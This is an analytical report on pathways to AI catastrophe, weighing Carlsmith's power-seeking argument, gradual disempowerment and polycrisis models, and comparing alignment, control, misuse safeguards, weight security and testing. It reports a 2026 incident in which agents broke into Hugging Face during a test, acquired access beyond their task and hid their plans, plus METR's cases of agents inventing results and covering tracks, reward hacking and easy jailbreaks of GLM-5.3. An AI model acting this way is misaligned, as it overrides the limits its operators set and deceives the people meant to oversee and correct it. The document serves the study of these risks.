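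There have been other such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment, inventing results or trying to cover their tracks. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed smaller cases of their own.

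The agents could clearly plan, and they worked on a problem for days, dividing the work among themselves. This makes Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise look low, though it doesn't prove that the agents outperformed the best human hackers or understood much about power over people. The second premise also looks more likely, since OpenAI already trains and sells systems in which several agents work together. If we set both premises to 100% and leave the rest unchanged, the product of Carlsmith's probabilities nearly doubles, to 9.9%.

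Premise 3 also gains some support. OpenAI had worked hard to find and correct reward hacking, its term for agents earning rewards in ways nobody intended, but complex cheating still became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced it. This is specification gaming, the first of the two technical causes. But one failure doesn't prove that an aligned system is much harder to build. OpenAI has since tightened its alignment requirements, and the behaviour of its next models will be better evidence.

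Nothing close to the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 or the loss of human power in premise 5 has happened. The incidents still bear on premise 4, because Carlsmith's optimism depended partly on people responding to warning shots, and OpenAI now calls the break-in a warning shot. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. After the break-in, it delayed some training and strengthened its safeguards. The break-in therefore had some effect where smaller warnings had failed, which fits Carlsmith's view better than Soares's, though it is too early to know how long the effect will last.

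The break-in also supports the critics' point about missing routes. Premise 4 is about systems that somebody has deployed, but the model behind most of the activity was for internal research only. Carlsmith says in a footnote that his premises don't cover unintentional deployment, which closely resembles what happened in this break-in, the first well-known case of AI agents attacking another company.

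### Exceeding a task or seeking power?

Early reports emphasised the agents' narrow aim. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of the agent as "hyperfocused" on its score. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the agents did the job they were given but went far beyond what they were allowed to do. That is misalignment, but not yet the kind Carlsmith worries about, in which a system gains power over people and tries to keep it.

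Much of OpenAI's later analysis supports this reading. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Many agents kept going for days after finding an answer because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. The extra work earned them no points. Agents might have stopped much sooner if they could have declared a task impossible without penalty.

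Other details fit less well. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably acting without authorisation, so they had some idea that they were doing something wrong. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began acquiring access and information that might be useful to the group. Access helps with many tasks, so agents acquired it before they had a particular use for it, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The Indian Express adds that the agents tried to keep their plans secret.

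The agents seem to have sought power as a means to an end, within a few computer networks and for a short time. The evidence doesn't show that they had any lasting aim or wanted to keep their access after the test. That should reassure us more about these agents than about the pathway, because Carlsmith's argument requires only an objective that power would help with, not a desire for power itself, and a high score on a test was enough of an objective here. Whether agents value power beyond the task at hand matters more for choosing safeguards. Developers can change the task if the problem is an impossible task with no way out, but they have to change the training if agents have learned to value access in general.

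Outsiders can't yet tell how much of each there was. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Although the behaviour had begun in May, OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They spent only a few days in OpenAI's offices, and the AI models they used to analyse the records often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily, METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express.

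METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations in future. They would study the training data and rerun the models under different conditions to find out whether the agents would have done something worse given the chance.

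## What if catastrophe builds up without a single decisive path?

Carlsmith's pathway depends on AI systems that seek power, but people might also lose power to systems that don't, as companies, governments and consumers let AI do more of the work people used to do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

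Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a month of disruption. Because the damage depends on the state of the society, a risk estimate has to account for that as well as the probability of the attack.

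Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't need a trigger. The argument has several premises. The most detailed objections come from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, and Kulveit replied to them in the comments.

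Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Voting and boycotts also help, but the argument gives them less weight. Its evidence includes rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. We don't know whether protections such as votes, property rights and pensions would survive if states no longer needed people's labour. Retired people in many democracies have all three while doing little paid work, but they live in states that still need everyone else's labour.

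The next premise is that AI will remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI could replace nearly all human labour, which has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but objects that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Kulveit answers that owning a share of everything is hard in an economy changing so fast, and that property rights and taxes both depend on the state. Another commenter points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. So the income may well still go to people, but perhaps to very few of them.

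Culture is also expected to drift. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but this limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas without people. The objection is that people with money will still choose what to watch and read, and won't copy those whom AI has visibly harmed. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want. He mentions that people in India and Pakistan, often with almost no economic power, influence right-wing debate in the United States through anonymous accounts.

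The premise about the state is the most disputed. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to please its citizens, and no soldiers who might refuse an order. The notes accept that ordinary people could lose influence this way, but question how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose theirs, especially if truthful AI advisers were warning them. The notes give a rough guess that, if technical alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

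Kulveit compares such leaders to the British king, whose officials do a great deal in his name without giving him a say. An AI system that serves an institution might not serve its leader. Another commenter objected that English kings lost most of their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state won't reliably correct one another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes. Even a remedy can move the problem from one system to another. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. But influence can also work in people's favour, and many governments did eventually restrict tobacco.

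The argument that most people would lose influence while a small elite keeps it seems considerably stronger than the argument that everyone would lose it. This matters for choosing safeguards, because others can try to persuade or restrain an elite that is still in charge.

### The polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) starts from more familiar harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of what each would cause alone, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

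The second claim is what distinguishes the model. Bales describes four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with others:

- Inequality and unemployment lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Responding to repeated attacks uses up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
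- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

From there he sees three routes to catastrophe. Power could be concentrated in very few hands for a long time. People could hand over so many decisions that no one is in control. Or AI systems could take over, and they would need less ability and less willingness to take risks if they already ran much of a weakened society. This last route links his model to Carlsmith's, because accumulated harm would make a misaligned system more likely to succeed.

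Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He acknowledges that harms can offset one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he sets these cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. We therefore can't use his model to estimate how likely a polycrisis is. The wider field has a similar gap. *Understanding Polycrisis: Definitions, Applications and Responses* notes that researchers still need to explain how stresses develop into dysfunction across several entangled systems.

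### Two harms that make each other worse

A sequence of steps is a poor way to represent a catastrophe that builds up gradually. Chin tried it for gradual loss of control, with a flowchart in which widespread use of AI displaces workers, who then can't afford to live. The flowchart has no feedback loops, although unemployed people also pay less tax and have less influence over how AI is used. To include such effects, an analyst needs variables that change one another over time, which ordinary Bayesian networks handle badly.

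Suppose (the numbers are invented) that AI-enabled cyberattacks alone would cost a country $10 billion a year, and unrest over lost jobs alone would also cost it $10 billion. Unrest ties up officials who would otherwise be dealing with the attacks, and the attacks disrupt the payments that keep unemployed people afloat. If each billion lost to one harm adds *k* billion to the other, the yearly damage from cyberattacks (*C*) and unrest (*U*) is:

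C = 10 + kU

U = 10 + kC

With *k* = 0.5, each harm costs $20 billion and the total is $40 billion, twice the sum of the two taken alone. The first $10 billion of each harm adds $5 billion to the other, which adds another $2.5 billion, and so on. The total depends heavily on *k*:

| Extra damage per billion (*k*) | Total damage per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion |
| 0.5 | $40 billion |
| 0.8 | $100 billion |
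| 0.9 | $200 billion |
| 1 or more | Grows without settling |

Going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the damage, and nobody could estimate such a number that precisely. A real society also wouldn't respond in such a regular way, so the example illustrates the mechanism but can't be used as a forecast.

The value of safeguards also changes. With *k* = 0.5, halving the direct damage from cyberattacks saves $10 billion instead of $5 billion, because it also reduces unrest. Giving the cybersecurity staff a protected budget, so that unrest no longer affects their work, saves $15 billion, even though it doesn't reduce the direct damage from either harm.

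With more harms, removing a single connection helps less. Suppose there are three harms of $10 billion each, and each $1 billion lost to one adds $0.25 billion to each of the others. The total is $60 billion, compared with $30 billion if they didn't interact, and removing one of the six connections only lowers it to about $51 billion. Backups that always worked would have blocked every route to the deaths in the hospital's fault tree, but no single barrier does that here, so anyone proposing one should estimate how much of the total it would remove.

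### Would institutions adapt?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, when people also notice what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

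The complaint is a little too strong, since Kasirzadeh's accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. But neither account includes an estimate of how strong the response would be, which could change the conclusion. Suppose each billion dollars lost to a harm also prompts reforms that prevent *r* billion of that harm. If *k* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, the two harms cost about $29 billion a year instead of $100 billion. If *r* is larger than *k*, the two harms together cost less than the sum of what each would cost alone.

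We can't tell from history how large *r* would be. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work, and that governments may use AI to predict protests and shut them down. If they are right, *r* would shrink when people needed it most.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Strong worker protection in Europe might soften the shock of job losses. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens will fall behind those that don't. How much this matters depends on how strongly countries compete, which neither side has measured.

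However, Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI may itself cause severe conflict, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Resistance could therefore both lead to reforms and add to the unrest.

According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the slow pace of the process is a reason to leave most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. This is reasonable if their ability to respond stays intact. But if *k* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while they waited, the yearly damage in the example would grow from $40 billion to $100 billion.

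### When every AI system does as it is told

Suppose every company has an AI manager that does exactly what the company wants. Each manager replaces staff to keep up with rivals and lobbies against rules that would slow this down. No system has disobeyed anyone, yet workers have lost both income and influence. System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for finding harm of this kind, but Barrett and colleagues haven't yet extended their table of prompts to systems without a single controller, such as an economy.

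Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* responds that well-aligned AI could warn people and help them coordinate, and that letting it make many decisions might be an improvement. But when its author tried to argue the other side, the case was stronger than expected. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may stop offering systems that embarrass them with honest answers. Anyone whose theory of change relies on alignment therefore has to show that people will get unwelcome advice from their AI systems and be able to act on it.

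Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as having governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues to support people and pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces companies' profits, the harder they will try to get around it. They also suggest faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent individual people, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

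The notes suggest that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. This would avoid a new political fight over payments every year, though people would still rely on the state to protect their investments.

### Could anyone see it coming?

Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves open where the danger thresholds lie and which early warnings would be reliable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of laws.

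These are measurable in principle, but they don't test the argument very well. Laws can become more complicated for many reasons. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may be getting exactly what its owners want, and the paper lists the difference between helpful assistance and loss of influence as an open research question. Good economic news wouldn't count against the argument either, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

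The premise that institutions serve people because they need people is easier to test. Researchers could compare regions where AI has replaced a lot of labour with similar regions where it hasn't, and check whether local governments in the first group have become less responsive to what residents want. Finding no difference after several years of heavy job losses would be evidence against the premise. If responsiveness fell, researchers could look at which protections, such as voting rules or widespread share ownership, had slowed the decline.

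## Which steps do alignment, control, security and resilience act on?

A criminal gang, a lone attacker with a virus, an AI system that seeks power and an economy that gradually stops needing people all lead to harm in different ways, so no single kind of safety work can stop them all. To see what each kind does, it helps to divide the path into stages. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use five, with a kind of measure that acts just before each one. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI-written phishing to steal weapons designs:

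| Stage | What happens | Measure just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing messages | Limit the capability, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to it | Limit its spread, for example by removing customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal writes to staff at an arms manufacturer | Avoid harmful use, for example by making staff contact details harder to find |
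| Initial harm | Someone falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the files | Defend, for example by letting very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the designs and builds the weapon | Remedy, for example by having left false documents among the real ones |

Measures at the first two stages change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three kinds of measure adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt. Prison sentences count as avoidance, even though they come after the crime, because their main purpose is to deter people from committing it.

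Road safety shows how much adaptation can achieve. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to measures such as seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. These measures did not require lowering cars' top speeds or making cars harder to buy.

Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on capability to become less practical as AI gets cheaper to develop. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company claimed it could match the model's performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build such models, and supervising them all becomes harder. Limits also block good uses, since a virology student may ask the same questions as a terrorist.

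### Where misalignment fits poorly

The five stages suit misuse because the person who wants to do harm usually starts outside the company and has to get hold of its model, whereas a misaligned system is already inside. In the Hugging Face break-in, the model behind most of the activity was for internal research, so the harm came before any diffusion. There may also be no user, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, where they suggest "operation" as a more general term than "use".

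In their own example of loss of control, institutions gradually hand more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale. One remedy they suggest is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles. This could work early on, but after a takeover no agency would have the power to do it. They also list under defence the work of making AI systems act as people wish, although by their own definitions a measure that changes the system itself belongs under development.

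A better sequence for misalignment might be this: training produces a system with unintended aims, somebody runs it, the system attempts something harmful, the attempt succeeds, and the damage grows until people can no longer reverse it. Diffusion isn't a necessary step, but it affects how many copies are running and how careful the people running them are.

### How a developer divides the problem

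*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend.

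AI companies combine training with safeguards around the model to address both misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, then monitor for suspicious use and restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Against misalignment, they try to train the model to have the intended aims, then add control measures as a safeguard. The safeguards are there in case the training fails, and how much protection they add depends on whether they fail for different reasons than the training does.

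Shah and colleagues leave out two other kinds of risk. One is harm that AI systems cause by mistake, which they expect ordinary testing to reduce. The other is structural risk, in which many people, organisations and AI systems together cause harm that changing any one person or system would not have prevented. This includes much of gradual disempowerment. They say that such risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily provide. A company could therefore carry out their whole plan and still do little about people slowly losing influence.

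They call the plan a research agenda, and it gives the purpose of each measure more often than evidence of its effect.

### Alignment training

Alignment training acts at the beginning of the misalignment pathway, by making developers less likely to produce a system with unintended aims. The main difficulty is that people can reward only behaviour they can judge. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to help people judge, for instance by having two copies of a model show a person the flaws in each other's answers. Even if people judged perfectly, the developer would have to assume that good behaviour in training will carry over to situations that training didn't cover.

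The evidence for that assumption is mixed at best. Reward hacking became more common in one of OpenAI's training runs despite the company's efforts, and METR's 44 incidents show that the leading companies' training leaves some misbehaviour in place. The incidents don't show how much misbehaviour the training prevents, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it. Better evidence would be a steady fall in misbehaviour from one model to the next, in tests that the models can't distinguish from real use. Looking inside a model to check its aims would be better still, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers can't do this yet.

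Alignment training doesn't stop developers from skipping it, or people from downloading a model and retraining it to help with attacks. Even when it works as intended, it can make a powerful system serve a company or government with bad intentions.

### Control

Control is meant to prevent serious harm even if alignment training has failed. It acts later in the sequence, after a system tries to do something harmful but before it succeeds.

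The value of control depends on how often alignment training fails. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a powerful system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that control would then have a 30% chance of failing to stop it causing serious harm. The total risk is 6%. Cutting the chance of control failing from 30% to 10% lowers the total risk by four percentage points. If the chance of misalignment were 2%, the same improvement would lower the total risk by 0.4 points. People may therefore disagree about the value of control research because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

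Control protects only against systems whose operators use it, so it doesn't help when a careless company runs a stolen copy. It isn't designed to stop human criminals, or to help when every system does as it is told and people lose influence anyway. It also assumes that people can still stop the system and will choose to when they find a problem. If they rely on other AI systems for help, it assumes that those systems aren't misaligned too, since misaligned systems might not report what they see.

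The Hugging Face incident is evidence both for and against control. OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents, but more than two months after their first unauthorised message and too late to prevent the intrusion. Developers can also look for weaknesses beforehand by having staff make a model attempt a harmless substitute for the real harm. A good result shows that the defences can stop that model and that team, but they may not stop a much more capable system.

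### Safeguards against misuse and protection of the weights

Safeguards against misuse make it harder for a person to get dangerous help from a model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares Anthropic's models with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Z.ai. Simple attempts to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while none succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

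This is a large difference, even allowing for a company testing its own product against a competitor's. But it shows only that safeguards can make one model less useful to someone who doesn't try very hard. For attacks to become less common, attackers must also lack a good alternative. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one developer adds safeguards and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system.

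The safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers and often remove its safeguards cheaply. Protecting the weights therefore acts at diffusion, and it lets the developer's other safeguards keep working. It also matters for misalignment, since a misaligned system might, as Shah and colleagues mention, recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company. But protecting the weights doesn't prevent harm done through the developer's ordinary service, and it no longer helps if the developer publishes them.

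The effect of security is hard to measure because an undetected theft looks the same as no theft. The evidence of what happens without tight protection is clearer. Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and somebody leaked it online within a week.

Both kinds of work rest on the assumption that no similar model is freely available. If one will become available within a few months, stealing the model gives a thief access only a few months sooner, and preventing the theft gains the developer only the same few months.

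### How long does restricted access last?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its lag is the time since a closed model, available only through its developer, first did as well. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own estimates of the lag in *Open-weight models*, using an index that combines many tests of capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the estimate from May 2026. Two other sources estimate the lag for hacking and other cybersecurity skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, based on a different general index.

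| Published | Source | Skills compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

These differences are too small, and the methods too varied, to show whether the lag is getting longer or shorter. UK AISI did find that the lag on its own tests had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025. The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in Raschka's comparison, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

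A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another Chinese model. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on public and private tests. A measured lag of four months would then really be nearly eight.

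By November 2026, the gap looked fairly small on at least one test, in which the testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81% of the objectives, while an open model from DeepSeek met 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

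Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates what restriction can do. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in April 2026 the company gave it only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities had arrived, including GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. Downloaded copies can't be taken back, and the model's developer, Z.ai, acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used it.

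We can estimate the value of such a delay using the invented example from the discussion of risk models, in which AI raised the gangs' expected damage from $20 million to $72 million a year. Over five years, the extra damage adds up to $260 million. Keeping the AI system from the gangs for five months would avoid about $22 million of this, or 8%. A defence that permanently removed a quarter of the extra damage would save $65 million over the same period.

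This undervalues restriction if AI keeps improving. Restriction may keep each new model from attackers for a few months, so attackers would always be using older models than defenders. That continuing head start is valuable if defenders can use it.

### What would defenders have to finish in that time?

After a software flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. The software company then has to send it out, and every user has to install it. For a hospital, installing it may mean restarting machines that patients depend on.

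AI has clearly helped find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper comparing 13 large American companies that had early access with 267 Chinese technology companies that couldn't get it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. But Anthropic chose the 13, and they may have differed from the others in many ways. The increase was about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China, which are probably a better match.

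This is the best evidence here that a head start changes what defenders do. The paper counted only flaws that companies disclosed, so it doesn't show that fewer attacks succeeded.

Suppose defenders have 10,000 flaws to fix and can get 1,500 fixes a month onto users' machines (an invented rate). They would still have 4,000 flaws open after four months, but none after seven. The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag could therefore matter a great deal, although in practice defenders would fix the worst flaws first and keep finding new ones.

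Getting fixes to users may be the slowest part of the process. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox whose fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. A fix can therefore help attackers until people install it, so companies need to shorten that wait. So many serious flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that some people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions reports of strained emergency teams but thinks the system appears to be working, with more people and money going into repairs. He expects the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

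A few months are almost certainly not enough to secure power grids and hospitals. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* says that Anthropic expects securing critical infrastructure to take years. In a few months, a hospital could more realistically test its backups, practise working on paper and install the most urgent fixes.

We also can't use the cyber figures to estimate how long there is to prepare for biological attacks. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. DNA screening needs laws and the cooperation of suppliers in many countries, so four months would be very little time to set it up.

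Resilience acts on use, initial harm and impact, and it works regardless of which model an attacker has. It depends on institutions preparing in advance and still functioning when they need those preparations. It can help against an AI takeover only before it happens. A misaligned system seeking money or computing power may have to break into the same networks as a criminal, so better security makes this harder.

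### Which work acts on which pathway?

| Work | Criminal cyberattack | Biological attack | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Little effect when a person wants the harm | Little effect when a person wants the harm | Makes a misaligned system less likely | Could provide honest advice, if people act on it |
| Control | No direct effect | No direct effect | Limits what a misaligned system can do | Little effect |
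| Misuse safeguards | Help until attackers have a similar open model | Help until attackers have a similar open model | Little effect | Little effect |
| Weight security | Prevents theft, but not publication | Prevents theft, but not publication | Helps keep a system from spreading to careless operators | Little effect |
| Resilience | Fixes, backups and help for victims | DNA screening, vaccines and hospital capacity | Makes takeover harder, but can't repair it | Rules on oversight and ownership, largely untested |

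The table shows which pathways each kind of work could affect, but not how large the effect would be. Some boundaries depend on definitions. For example, the table lists training a model to refuse criminals' requests as a misuse safeguard, though many people would call it alignment. The last column, gradual disempowerment, is the weakest because four of the five kinds of work concern particular AI systems, while gradual disempowerment is mostly about the institutions around them.

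### Prevent harms or reduce hazards?

Some critics of AI policy think it pays far too much attention to the model. They argue that harm results from people, organisations and technology acting together, so each company can make its own component less hazardous without making anybody safer. They would start from the harm, work backward to every place where someone could prevent it, and prefer measures that prevent it to measures that only make a model less hazardous. They also don't want AI companies to be in charge of choosing the measures, because much of the necessary expertise is in places like hospitals and emergency services.

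The hospital's fault tree supports this, since reliable backups would block more routes to the deaths than any restriction on the AI system would. Open-weight models strengthen the case, because safeguards on a closed model don't stop attackers who have an open-weight one that is nearly as good.

Shah and colleagues don't discuss this argument directly, but their paper contains a reply. For most risks, they also favour releasing a technology in stages, seeing what goes wrong and then fixing it. They think this approach is too dangerous for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so developers have to act on the hazard before there is any harm to study. They admit that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be useless or even counterproductive. Their plan also includes work to strengthen society's defences, and they say that governance is at least as important as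 the technical measures.

The critics seem right about most misuse, where there are many routes to harm and society can recover from some failures. Their preference is much harder to apply to an AI takeover. Working backward from a takeover leads to the model, because its aims cause the takeover, and society may not get a chance to learn from a failure and try again.

A company that publishes its model's weights needs a different reply, because it gives up most of its control over how people use the model. Z.ai argues that the same models help defenders, and it has offered to let open-source maintainers use one to scan their code for bugs. This will reduce harm if the maintainers, many of them volunteers, can fix the bugs and get the updates to users before attackers find the same flaws.

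## How do evaluation and governance reduce risk?

Testing an AI model lowers risk only if somebody sees the result and acts differently because of it, for example by holding the model back. Laws and company policies also work through people's decisions, so they can fail in some of the same ways.

### What a test is worth

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new model is dangerous with probability 10%. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100, and withholding any model costs 5 because people lose its benefits. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the developer withholds every model that the test flags and releases the others, the expected loss is

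0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) × 5 = 2 + 0.85 = 2.85

The 2 comes from dangerous models that the test misses. The 0.85 comes from withholding flagged models, slightly more than half of which are safe.

The test's value depends on what the developer would have done without it. The last column shows the results for a worse test, which catches only half of dangerous models.

| Developer | Loss without a test | Loss with the 80% test | Loss with the 50% test |
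|---|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise release | 10 | 2.85 | 5.7 |
| Would otherwise withhold | 5 | 2.85 | 5.7 |
| Releases whatever the result | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The worse test still helps a developer who would otherwise release the model, but a cautious developer, who would otherwise withhold it, does worse by relying on the test. A model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss is 5.8 from releasing it and 5 from withholding it. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 57% of dangerous models before a cautious developer should rely on it.

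The developer may also bear only part of the harm. A model flagged by the better test has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, its expected loss from releasing that model is 4.7, less than the 5 it loses by withholding it. It would therefore release the model, although the total expected harm is 47.

For a test to lower risk, it has to detect the danger, and someone has to report the result honestly to whoever decides. A threshold also has to separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones. The developer has to have committed to a response and then carry it out, and the response has to work. If the report, the threshold, the commitment and the action each work 90% of the time, the developer withholds only 66% of flagged models, and its expected loss is 5.3 instead of 2.85.

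### Valid tests and honest reports

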